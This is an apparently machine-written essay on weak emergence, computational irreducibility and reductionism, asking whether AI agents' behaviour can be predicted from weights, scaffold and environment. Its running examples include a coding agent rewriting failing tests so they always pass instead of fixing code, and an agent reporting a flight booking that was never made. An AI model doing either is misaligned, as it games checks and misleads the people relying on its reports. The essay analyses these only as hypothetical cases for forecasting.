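# Reductionism, weak emergence and computational irreducibility in explaining AI agent behavior

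## What it means to predict an AI agent from its parts

An AI agent is a neural network that ordinary computer code runs in a loop, turning the network's outputs into actions and feeding the results back as inputs. The network takes text encoded as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A training procedure sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, by adjusting them over a vast number of examples. Anyone with the file of weights can read each one exactly, yet agents still do things their builders did not expect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under a written policy. The model found a loophole in the policy and failed the test as designed, but got the customer a better result than the designers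 had in mind.

Reductionism, in its simplest form, is the view that a whole is nothing more than its parts and their arrangement. People use weak emergence and computational irreducibility to explain why AI agents surprise those who accept this view. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulation, which means working through every step of the process in order. A process is computationally irreducible if no way of deriving its later states takes much less computation than simulating it. People who apply these ideas to AI agents disagree about whether an agent's behavior might be unpredictable even to someone who understood its network completely, or might only take a lot of computation to predict.

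### The loop

A programmer might ask a coding agent to make a software project's failing automated tests pass. These tests are small programs that check whether the main code does its job. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this sort of work. The code around the neural network assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the programmer's request. The network then produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the tokens form a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the code executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the network again. The loop ends when the network produces a message to the user instead of a tool call. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

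The code surrounding the model is called the scaffold, or harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness controls what text reaches the model, which actions it can take and what record persists from step to step. Everything else, including the files, the user and the internet, is the environment. The line between scaffold and environment is partly a matter of convenience. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts tools as part of the environment, because agents that all have the same tools can differ only in their networks or scaffolds.

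Two lines are enough to write the loop down:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts the steps. The state $s_t$ is the information available to the agent at step $t$, which consists of the prompt text and any notes the scaffold keeps in memory. The policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns each possible action $a$ a probability that depends on the state, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, which stay fixed throughout the run. The symbol $\sim$ means that the agent samples its action $a_t$ from those probabilities. The observation $o_t$ is what the environment sends back, such as the error message from a failed test. The function $f$ is the scaffold's rule for producing the next state from the old state, the action and the observation. In the simplest case, it appends the action and the observation to the prompt.

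Each line leaves out some detail. The network outputs tokens, so one action can depend on thousands of random draws. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) gives the probability of a whole sequence as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the state and the tokens before it. A fixed parser then extracts an executable command from the sequence. For $f$, simply appending to the history works only until the history outgrows the context window, the largest number of tokens the network can handle at once. Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the network wrote a summary, which became the new input. If such a summary dropped the sentence "leave the tests alone", every later step would proceed without it. Long-term memory adds another filter. In the set-up that *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes, the agent retrieves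 only the notes relevant to the current step, and the rest have no effect on the next action.

### Whether the same start gives the same run

If someone holds the starting state, every observation and every random draw constant, both lines are ordinary functions and the run can go only one way. Holding the draws constant is easy because a computer's random number generator repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. An operator can also avoid random draws altogether by having the system take the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

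A small source of unpredictability remains because computers round their results. With rounded numbers, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, so the order of addition matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reported that the same model, with the same seed and greedy decoding, gave significantly different outputs when the number of processors, their type or the batch size changed. The same additions in the same order still round the same way. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab attribute most of the variation to how servers batch requests, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows their account. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the batch size changes with demand. Changing the batch size changes the order of addition, so a user's output can depend very slightly on how many other people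 are using the service.

The lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of the small open model Qwen3-8B were then identical to the last bit, though throughput fell by about 61.5%. That is a large loss, but plainly an engineering problem. The variation looks small on a commercial service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service, outputs diverged rarely and at a small number of token positions. A chatbot's user might never notice, but in an agent, one changed token can mean a different command, and the result of that command appears in every later prompt.

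An agent is still predictable in principle, because the batch in which its requests are processed can be recorded like any other fact. Mark Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* uses the term "micro facts" for the facts that determine a system's behavior: the states of its parts, the rules by which they change, anything that enters from outside and any chance events. For an agent, these are the weights, the scaffold's code, the starting state, the random draws, the order of the arithmetic and the observations. The observations are difficult to include in a prediction because they depend on an environment that nobody may be able to compute ahead of time.

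### Weights, understanding and derivation

"We know exactly how it works" can mean at least three things when said of an AI agent. The first is that we have the weights and the code that runs them. The second is that we have a mechanistic understanding of the network, meaning a tested account of which internal parts compute what and how they together produce its outputs. The third is that we have derived a behavior, meaning we have worked out, by whatever method, what the agent will do in a given situation.

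*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares having a network's weights to being a physicist who could see every particle with the naked eye and move each one at will. Researchers can measure any value inside a network exactly, repeat any experiment, and change one number to see what follows, but they still do not understand the system. Physicists start from phenomena and look for the mathematics, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for the mechanisms inside networks, start with the mathematics and run experiments to find out what it means. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind takes a similar view in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that because a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, failures of prediction come less from a gap between theory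 and reality than from the difficulty of understanding the network.

Predicting an AI agent from its parts is difficult partly because single neurons, which researchers can read directly, often have no clear job. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, and researchers therefore look for more spread-out components. The paper holds that a mechanistic explanation identifies components and shows, through their effects on what the system does, that they play a definite causal role. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, because it can give the right answers by a different route.

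Understanding a model's parts clearly helps to predict its behavior in some cases. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "phone" as a phone, an error that ordinary reliability testing would not have found. They also found neurons in the network that respond both to images and to text. This made it easy to explain the error and to predict that other labels would cause similar ones. But that prediction is only about a general type of error. To find out how CLIP would classify a half-hidden apple with a faded label, one would probably still have to run it.

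It is even more common to derive an agent's behavior without understanding it. A programmer who lets the coding agent run finds out which files it edits but not why. It is also an open question how much of a network's workings people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that interpretability is intractable if it is false. Nguyen allows that some networks may have no short description that a person could follow. Nobody has a complete mechanistic understanding of a large network, so the question of what it would let us predict is hypothetical.

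### Reductionism, supervenience and Laplace's demon

Reductionism can be ontological, causal or explanatory. Ontological reduction is a claim about what exists, namely that the whole is nothing "over and above" its parts. That formula comes from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* takes it as a starting point. Causal reduction is the claim that whatever the whole brings about, it brings about through the causal powers of its parts. Explanatory reduction is the claim that facts about the parts explain the facts about the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* says that one sort of reduction does not simply entail another. For example, an organism can consist entirely of molecules even if biology cannot be turned into a branch of chemistry.

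For AI agents, the ontological and causal claims of reductionism are hard to dispute. When the coding agent edits a file, the causes are arithmetic, the scaffold's code and the environment's responses, and a log could in principle record all of them. The dispute is over the explanatory claim. Bedau takes weak emergence to limit only that claim and to be compatible with the other two. He leaves aside theories that define emergence by an observer's surprise, which seems right for agents, because builders can be surprised by behavior they could easily have worked out.

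Critics sometimes call mechanistic interpretability reductionist, usually meaning that its method is to study a system at its lowest level. Williams and colleagues reject the charge because mechanisms exist at many levels, and an explanation in terms of large components can be as mechanistic as one in terms of neurons.

Every form of reductionism requires at least supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when any difference in A requires a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same shapes and colors as the original, since those supervene on the arrangement of the paint. But it may sell for far less, and it is not by El Greco, because price and authorship depend on things outside the canvas.

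An agent's behavior supervenes on the full list of micro facts, so two runs in which the agent behaves differently must also differ somewhere on that list. Its behavior does not supervene on the weights alone, because the same network may act quite differently in another scaffold. Different micro facts can also produce the same behavior, as when two unlike networks fix a bug with the same edit. Philosophers generally agree that reduction requires supervenience. But supervenience doesn't explain how anyone could find out what the micro facts imply, so it is not enough if reduction also requires that somebody be able to know the connection.

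In his *Essay on probabilities*, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, later called Laplace's demon, that knows every force in nature and the position of every body and can analyze all these data. For it "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or the past. The demon has unlimited powers of calculation, but determinism is only the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature together fix everything that follows, whether or not anyone could work it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* holds that for finite agents inside the world, determinism and predictability have no logical connection, and that no such agent could have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world like ours.

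A researcher who has a coding agent's weights is closer to the position of Laplace's demon than any physicist has been, because the agent is far smaller than the universe and the network's laws and state are known exactly. Unlike the demon, the researcher doesn't know in advance what the agent will observe and has limited computing power. Laplace wrote that the demon would capture all motions in a single formula, which leaves unclear whether it would use a shortcut or a simulation. An astronomer who puts a date into a formula and reads off a planet's position is using a shortcut, while one who calculates the position at every moment up to that date is simulating. The difference doesn't matter to a demon with unlimited computing power, but it matters a good deal when a researcher tries to predict an agent.

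### Three terms from the theory of computation

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states, such as black or white. All the cells update together at each time step, following one rule under which a cell's next state depends only on the cell and its near neighbors. The micro facts are the rule and the starting pattern, which can take only a few lines to write down. Bedau illustrates weak emergence with cellular automata, which he calls a typical kind of system in complexity science. They suit this purpose because nothing about them is hidden, so any difficulty in predicting them must come from something other than ignorance of the parts.

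A universal computer can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of the task. Alan Turing defined the idea precisely with the universal Turing machine. A laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory.

A class of questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. The standard example is whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. One can often prove whether a particular program stops, even though no algorithm can settle the question for every program and input. A class can be decidable even if the algorithm would need longer than the age of the universe to finish, but more time or a faster machine does not make an undecidable class decidable.

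### Four questions about one agent

Whether we can predict what the coding agent will do depends on what we want to know about it and its failing tests.

The *trajectory question* is exactly what the agent will do at each step of one run, including which files it will edit, in what order, and with which commands. Anthropic uses "trajectory" in much the same sense, for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the tool calls and intermediate results. A full answer requires predicting every random draw and every observation correctly.

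The *coarse question* is whether one run will have some broad feature, whatever its details. For example, will the agent rewrite a failing test so that it always passes, instead of fixing the code? Many different trajectories end this way, so a forecast could be right about the ending even if it was wrong about every step before it. Checking the forecast means looking at the final state of the project. Anthropic distinguishes this "outcome" from the record of the run, because an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

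The *rate question* is how often a behavior occurs over a specified range of situations, such as the share of runs in which an agent alters the tests. Answering it requires specifying the projects, the instructions and the amount of randomness, then running the agent repeatedly. Anthropic advises several trials per task because results vary from run to run, and calculates that an agent that succeeds three times in four has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Even rare misconduct becomes likely over many runs. If the agent alters the tests in one run out of a hundred, the chance that it does so at least once in the next hundred runs is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Even 300 runs without altered tests are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true rate of about 1%.

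The *universal question* is whether the behavior occurs on any possible input. Inputs include every possible project, every wording of the request, and any text the agent might read in a file or on a web page. Kästner and Crook note that exhaustive testing is often infeasible because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of just 1,000 tokens. A single input that triggers the behavior is enough to answer yes, but answering no requires an argument about how the agent works, because no one could run enough tests to rule the behavior out.

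Answering one of these questions can answer another, but the reverse may not hold. The full trajectory of a run also gives the coarse answer for that run. If no situation can produce a behavior, its rate is zero over any range of situations, but a measured rate of zero, even over a million runs, doesn't show that no situation can produce it. Knowing that the rate is three in a hundred gives the programmer almost no help in predicting the next run. That rate may be all a company with ten thousand such customers needs to know, unless one of them is deliberately choosing inputs to make the agent misbehave.

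## Weak emergence: properties that can be derived only by simulation

A programmer may know that a coding agent alters the tests in three runs out of a hundred, yet have no better way to learn whether it will do so in the next run than to run it. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) builds a theory of emergence around cases like this, where the only way to learn the outcome is to go through the process. Bedau refined the theory in a 2002 paper, the source of the term "micro facts".

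A tornado consists entirely of air and water, yet it keeps its shape and moves as a single thing. Emergent phenomena like this seem to depend on their parts and also to be autonomous from them, and it is not obvious how both could be true. The theory starts from this puzzle, which Bedau doubts has a single correct solution. He distinguishes three kinds of emergence, each with a different notion of autonomy.

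### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. For example, a cup of water is transparent, while a single water molecule is neither transparent nor opaque. The definition is broad and includes properties that are easy to derive from facts about the parts. Individual points have no shape, so being a circle is nominally emergent, but anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a center can conclude that they form a circle. Philosophers call such easily derived properties resultant.

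At the other extreme, a strongly emergent property supervenes on the parts but has causal powers that the parts do not account for, even in principle.

Weakly emergent properties lie between resultant and strongly emergent ones. Bedau quotes the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote that even for someone who knows the components' properties and how they interact, it is "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". Bedau defines a nominally emergent property of a system S as weakly emergent exactly when it is "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation". He gives the definition for systems in which the state of the whole is the combined state of the parts, and each part changes by an explicit rule that depends on its own state and its neighbors' states. Simulating such a system means applying the rule to every part, combining the results,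 and repeating for the next time step. Strongly emergent properties fail the definition because they cannot be derived at all, and resultant properties fail it because they can be derived without simulation.

### What the definition leaves open

Whether a property is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for deriving the properties of some class of systems, we would learn that those properties had never been weakly emergent. The definition also doesn't depend on how fast people can calculate. Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that computes without error and many orders of magnitude faster than any person. Its derivations of weakly emergent properties might look instantaneous to us, but it would still have to go through every step.

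This makes weak emergence objective but hard to establish. Failing to find a shortcut, even after a long search, does not prove that none exists. Bedau admits that he has no proof for his own main example and that we generally lack such proofs, but he argues that claims of weak emergence can still have strong empirical support without proof, as most scientific claims do.

Weak emergence comes in degrees. In the core case, a finite simulation that is feasible to run is the only way to derive the property, even in principle. In a somewhat weaker case, a shortcut exists in principle, but in practice people have to simulate. In a somewhat stronger case, only simulation would work, and the simulation is infeasible or never ends. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, points to the philosopher Paul Hovda's formal measure of the simulation effort needed to derive something. *From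 "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) treats mere infeasibility as a trivial barrier and looks for deeper ones between knowing a system's rules and having a good high-level model of it.

A coding agent is an open system, meaning that it exchanges things with its surroundings. Since the micro facts include whatever enters from outside, ignorance of the environment cannot make a behavior weakly emergent. A forecast of the agent's behavior could fail because the forecaster doesn't know which files and web pages it will read, but the behavior is weakly emergent only if a forecaster who knew those inputs would still have to simulate the agent to predict it. Bedau concedes that we cannot have such complete knowledge of open systems, so we can predict their weakly emergent properties only "in principle".

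### The Game of Life

Bedau's favorite example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on an endless square grid where each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbors, counting diagonals. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbors are alive; otherwise it dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive.

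Some patterns are easy to work out. A block, which is a two-by-two square of living cells, never changes. Each of its cells has three living neighbors and so survives, and no dead cell nearby touches more than two living cells, so none comes alive.

A blinker is three living cells in a vertical line. The two end cells have one living neighbor each and die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly to its left and right each touch all three living cells, so they come alive. The line is now horizontal, and by the same reasoning it is vertical again one step later. A billion is an even number, so anyone can tell that the blinker will be vertical after a billion steps without computing them.

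The R pentomino has five living cells, two more than the blinker. Three form a vertical line, the fourth is to the left of the middle one, and the fifth is to the right of the top one. The pattern spreads irregularly, leaves debris behind, and throws off gliders, which are five-cell patterns that reappear every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. It settles down after 1,103 steps. If it had kept producing gliders, it would have grown forever, because each one adds five living cells. Apart from the gliders, which travel away, it leaves still and blinking patterns that fit inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau wrote in 1997 that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out that the growth stops was to run the game, and he concluded that the limit on the R pentomino's growth is weakly emergent.

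Bedau dropped the words "as far as anyone knows" in 2002, but he had not found a proof. Conway proved that a suitable starting pattern in the Game of Life works as a universal computer, because gliders can serve as signals and patterns that produce and destroy them can serve as logic gates. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. But this does not rule out a short argument about the R pentomino in particular.

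The same game also shows that it can be easy to estimate how often a property occurs even when the property is hard to derive in each case. Bedau considers whether a pattern will produce a glider within 100 steps that lasts for at least 12 steps. He shows two random starting patterns, one with a glider emerging by step 26 and another that had produced none by step 115. He thinks that for most patterns, nobody could tell without simulating them. But running a large number of random patterns gives a quite accurate estimate of the share that produce gliders. In the terms used for the coding agent, the answer to the coarse question is weakly emergent in most runs, but the rate question can be answered by sampling.

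### Laws found by watching

A small change to the rule gives a very different game. In 3-3 Life, a dead cell still needs three living neighbors to come alive, but a living cell now survives only if it has exactly three. Conway's blinker dies out in two steps because its middle cell has only two living neighbors. Bedau ran both games from the same random start, a 50-by-50 square with 30% of its cells alive. The Game of Life took more than 700 steps to settle and left more than sixty small patterns and a few gliders. 3-3 Life had collapsed by step 14 to one still pattern and six that oscillate. He reports that 3-3 Life collapses this way from any start, and calls this a law of the game.

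The law does not give the exact end state. One still has to simulate the system to find out which small patterns will remain and where, so Bedau counts the end state as weakly emergent. He says the same of the fact that 3-3 Life never grows without limit. He argues that we know this only from observation, as we know that a rock can break a window, whereas the conclusion of a derivation has to follow with certainty from the micro facts.

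This last claim seems premature by Bedau's own standard. If 3-3 Life never grows without limit, there may be a short proof of it that nobody has written down, and the mere existence of such a proof would mean that the absence of growth is not weakly emergent. Observation also cannot exclude a rare pattern, perhaps a designed one, that grows forever. Neither possibility matters much for forecasting a random start, because the law gives the right answer without simulating the new case, whether or not the property is weakly emergent. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* defines emergence as this kind of discovery, in which an observer learns from experience a concise model that predicts well and that the observer could not have derived from the rules alone.

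Norman Packard's model of evolution is a more elaborate example. Simulated organisms move around a grid in search of resources. Their genes determine how they respond to what is near them, and mutate when they reproduce. Bedau describes a version in which each organism's mutation rate is itself a gene. Over many simulations, the rates tended to fall to between about 0.1% and 1%, high enough for behavior to keep changing but low enough that genes were not constantly scrambled. When the experimenters randomized all the genes for behavior at step 333,333 of one run, the average mutation rate rose sharply while the organisms adapted again, then fell back. No rule in the model sets a target for the mutation rate. Bedau and his colleagues predicted the pattern by reasoning about what evolution needs, then confirmed it by running the model.

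### An accidental stream and a glider gun

Some weakly emergent properties reveal nothing about how a system is organized. Bedau compares two patterns in the Game of Life that each send out six evenly spaced gliders along the same path. The first is an irregular, constantly changing heap of cells that happens to emit them, and the only explanation of its gliders is the history of every cell involved. The second is a glider gun, a pattern that produces gliders at regular intervals, every 46 steps in Bedau's example. We can explain its gliders cell by cell too, but we can also explain them by saying that the pattern is a gun and that guns produce gliders.

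Bedau thinks that explaining the stream by the gun adds information missing from the histories of the cells. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have made six more. Many guns with different arrangements of cells produce the same kind of stream. The accidental stream is weakly emergent too, but the difficulty of deriving it is merely an obstacle for us, whereas the gun is a real higher-level structure. Bedau gives a similar analysis of a traffic jam during a transit strike. Each car has its own history, but there were so many on the road that everyone would have been late even if those histories had been different.

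Many different arrangements of cells are guns, and someone who recognizes one can predict its gliders for as long as nothing disturbs it. Nobody could do that with the heap. The comparison is therefore not empty, though it may seem circular because the gun would still have produced gliders with different cells if they still formed a gun, and the heap would also have produced its gliders if it had remained the same heap. The difference between the gun and the heap may be one of degree, since a pattern can be more or less robust to changes in its details.

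The distinction also applies to agents. Suppose a coding agent alters a test in one run, after an unusual series of random draws and misleading error messages. If changing almost any of these would have led to an honest repair, the episode resembles the accidental stream. But if the agent alters tests in many projects, under many wordings of the request, whenever an honest repair takes too long, then something about the agent probably explains all these cases, and identifying it would help predict the next one.

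A glider gun also affects individual cells. A cell in the path of the gliders comes alive as each one arrives, stays alive for four steps, and is then dead for 42. Philosophers call the influence of a whole on its parts downward causation. Some suspect that it is incoherent, or that the parts already cause everything that happens, so the whole causes nothing. Bedau argues that weak emergence avoids both problems. The gun is nothing more than its cells changing by the rule, so the gun and its cells are not competing causes. The gun also affects only what happens later, so it never changes the conditions from which it arose.

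### Whether weak emergence is only in the mind

Weak emergence could still depend on the observer. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests this in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), where he defines a phenomenon as weakly emergent if it is *unexpected* given the principles that govern the lower level. In a note from his time as a graduate student, included in the paper, he writes that emergence "is a psychological property" and depends on what an observer finds interesting and difficult to deduce. On this view, a builder who understood an agent better would find less emergence in it, whereas on Bedau's view the builder would only learn how much emergence the agent already had.

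Bedau considers three reasons for thinking that weak emergence is only in the mind: it lacks the irreducible causal powers of strong emergence, we may call something emergent merely because we do not know a simpler explanation, and what counts as a complex explanation may depend on human abilities. He replies that weak emergence is a complex pattern in nature's network of small-scale causes, and that this network exists independently of any mind. Explaining a weakly emergent property requires following the local interactions as they unfold, which he calls "crawling the causal web", because no shorter explanation exists.

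This is a good answer to the charge about human abilities, since the supercalculator would have to do the same. It works less well against the charge of ignorance. Whether a shortcut exists does not depend on what we know, but we often believe that none exists because nobody has found one. A claim that some agent's behavior is weakly emergent could be objective in meaning and still be wrong, and finding one shortcut might be enough to show this.

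Bedau's definition also applies very widely. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor, who defended strong emergence, mentioned a knife's capacity to slice bread as the sort of property that emergence theorists do not usually have in mind. Bedau accepts that this capacity may well be weakly emergent with respect to the knife's molecules. He regards weak emergence as the rule rather than the exception, and thinks the main task is to find the interesting cases. Calling an agent's behavior weakly emergent therefore does not show that the agent is special.

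### What counts as a simulation

A definition that depends on the words "only by simulation" needs a clear boundary between simulation and other methods. Alan Baker, whom Berenstain cites in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, takes Bedau to mean applying the update rule step by step. But this boundary is hard to draw even for the R pentomino. Its grid is infinite, so a simulator skips the empty regions, relying on the fact that dead cells surrounded by dead cells stay dead. A run of 1,103 steps also shows the pattern only up to step 1,103. Further simulation could never establish that the pattern will not grow again, because there would always be later steps. To reach that conclusion, one has to reason that blocks stay put, blinkers repeat, and the departing gliders will not hit anything. The derivation therefore combines simulation with shortcuts. Bedau's definition can accommodate this if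 it requires only that every derivation include simulation.

Once someone has run the R pentomino, anyone can look up the result without simulating it. If looking it up counted as a shortcut, nothing would remain weakly emergent after its first run. The natural remedy is to count the simulation that produced the result as part of the derivation. For the same reason, a stored record of what an agent did on a particular input does not show that its behavior on that input could be derived without simulation.

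The steps needed to derive a system's behavior also depend on what one takes its parts to be. Bedau accepts that a property can be weakly emergent relative to one choice of parts and not another. He considers this mostly an abstract possibility, but it matters in practice for AI agents. One could in principle derive an agent's output by simulating the electrons moving through the processor's transistors, but nobody does, because the arithmetic gives the same tokens with far less work. The arithmetic is therefore a shortcut relative to the electrons. Whether there is also a shortcut relative to the arithmetic is a separate question, and it is usually what people mean when they ask whether an agent is predictable.

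### Berenstain and Wilson on what underivability shows

Berenstain thinks that Bedau's definition is too broad. Suppose a cellular automaton goes from one patternless state to another, and only simulation could show which one comes next. The new state would count as weakly emergent even though nothing about it is organized or calls for explanation. Berenstain therefore requires that the state also be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it has a complete description shorter than a list of all its cells. A row of a thousand white cells is highly compressible, whereas a row colored by coin tosses almost certainly is not. A compressible state can still be impossible to predict without simulation, so the two conditions are separate.

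The condition is weaker than it looks, because Berenstain measures compressibility by the length of the shortest program that outputs the state, with no limit on how long the program runs. The instruction "start with an R pentomino and apply the rule 800 times" is a short program. Any state that a simple rule produces from a simple start in a modest number of steps is therefore compressible, however disordered it looks. The condition can exclude only states whose disorder comes from a random start or from chance events during the run. Berenstain borrows a stricter idea from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, that a real pattern must also support predictions about unobserved cases. This requirement comes closer to distinguishing a glider gun from a heap of cells.

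Berenstain's larger aim is to answer the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who holds that Bedau has described a limit on knowledge rather than a kind of emergence in the world. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) takes metaphysical emergence to require that a thing depend materially on its parts at each moment, yet be distinct from them and have causal efficacy of its own. A property that only simulation can derive may not meet this requirement, because it may be identical with an arrangement of the parts, however hard it is to derive. Wilson also holds that a large-scale pattern is not enough to show that the whole is autonomous.

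Berenstain replies that some limits on knowledge reflect the nature of things. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, and we conclude that no such pairing exists, not that people lack some ability. Berenstain also discusses Baker's comparison with irrational numbers, which nobody can express as a ratio of two whole numbers because of a fact about the numbers themselves. If a limit holds for every possible observer, something in the world presumably explains it.

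The reply has force where there is a proof, as Cantor had, but Bedau had none for the R pentomino. Even with a proof, it would establish less than Wilson asks for, since there may be no shortcut for deriving a thing's behavior even if the thing has no causal powers beyond those of its parts. Bedau and Wilson disagree partly about what should be called "metaphysical". Neither position gives a reason to think that a weakly emergent property cannot be derived at all. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a later critique of theories that base emergence on computation, describes weakly emergent things as reducible to their bases and so unpredictable only in practice.

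### Strong emergence

To claim that an agent's behavior cannot be derived even in principle is to claim strong emergence. Chalmers (2006) warns in *Strong and weak emergence* that people often confuse this idea with weak emergence because the two share a name. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. If such phenomena exist, the known laws of physics are incomplete, and nature must have further fundamental laws that connect the lower level to the higher one.

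Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a color-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He adds that it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. He concludes that the state of a brain determines a person's experience only because of laws of nature beyond those of physics. He thinks a being like Laplace's demon, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce everything else, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics.

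These arguments concern whether there is experience and what it is like. They do not show that consciousness changes what a physical system does. That would require a stronger kind of downward causation than the glider gun's, with laws under which certain large-scale arrangements make the parts behave differently than they would under their ordinary laws. Chalmers considers this coherent and suggests that quantum measurement may be an example on some interpretations, but he knows of no compelling evidence for it outside quantum mechanics. Bedau admits that strong emergence is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic". He observes that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Roger Sperry and Michael Polanyi, by then about 25 years old, which one would not expect in a thriving area of research.

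### What follows for a network's outputs

If a neural network were conscious, and consciousness were strongly emergent as Chalmers believes, the network would still compute its next token with the same multiplications and additions. Only strong downward causation could change that. The machine would then produce different tokens from those its weights and code determine, and an engineer could detect the difference by repeating the arithmetic on other hardware. Rounding and batch size also cause small discrepancies between machines, but these have ordinary explanations, and engineers can remove them.

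A network's outputs are therefore at most weakly emergent, and they are not weakly emergent if there is a shortcut for deriving them. Chalmers lists connectionist networks, an older name for neural networks, among the standard examples of emergence, and notes that their high-level behavior is deducible from the low-level rules, "perhaps with great difficulty". The same holds for an agent's actions, provided that the micro facts include everything the environment sends. If a coding agent's edit to a test is weakly emergent, someone who had the weights, the scaffold, the random draws and the observations could derive the edit by running the same computation on another machine. The only further claim is that no derivation would take much less work, and this needs evidence for AI agents just as it does for the R pentomino.

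## Computational irreducibility: when no faster route to the answer exists

Twelve years before Bedau's *Weak Emergence*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) began *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* from the observation that physicists use computations to describe nature and that computers are themselves physical systems. One can always work out what a system will do by simulating every step, but Wolfram conjectured that for many systems no faster method exists. Bedau later treated this idea as nearly the same as the one behind his own phrase "only by simulation".

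Wolfram gave the longest statement of the idea in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). The book contrasts it with traditional theory, which Wolfram says relies on shortcuts such as the formula for a planet's orbit. It shows three cellular automata side by side. Two produce simple repeating patterns, so anyone can work out a late row without tracing the earlier ones. The third "appears to be computationally irreducible", though Wolfram gives no formal proof.

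Irreducibility should be common if a broader conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is right. According to *Setting the Demons Loose*, the most important part of the conjecture is that any process that doesn't settle into a constant or oscillating pattern is a universal computer. A predictor would then have no more computing ability than the system it was meant to outrun.

Part of this reasoning rests on a theorem that some tasks require a minimum number of steps. For example, programs can compute some functions in about $n^2\log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$. A universal machine can run the programs for these tasks, so a method that always reached the machine's results much sooner would beat the minimum. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about $\log^2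 n$, which grows very slowly.

This covers all the inputs of a universal machine taken together, but many single inputs are easy to predict, such as a program that prints zeros forever. The same caution applies to rule 110, one of the 256 simplest cellular automata that Wolfram studied. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, but it needs a carefully designed starting row to compute anything in particular. His proof doesn't show how hard it is to predict rule 110 from a single black cell.

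### Chaos, intractability and undecidability

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change everything. Forecasts fail because nobody can measure the start with infinite precision. Irreducibility has nothing to do with measurement, since the start of a cellular automaton can be a single black cell, about which there is nothing left to find out. A chaotic process can also have a shortcut. The equation

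$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

is a textbook example of chaos, but it has an exact solution, $x_n = \sin^2(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0})$. Anyone who knew $x_0$ to enough digits could jump straight to step $n$. If a computer rounds every $x_n$ to a fixed number of digits, its results soon part ways with the formula, and Zwirn and Delahaye list this rounded version among the processes that may be irreducible.

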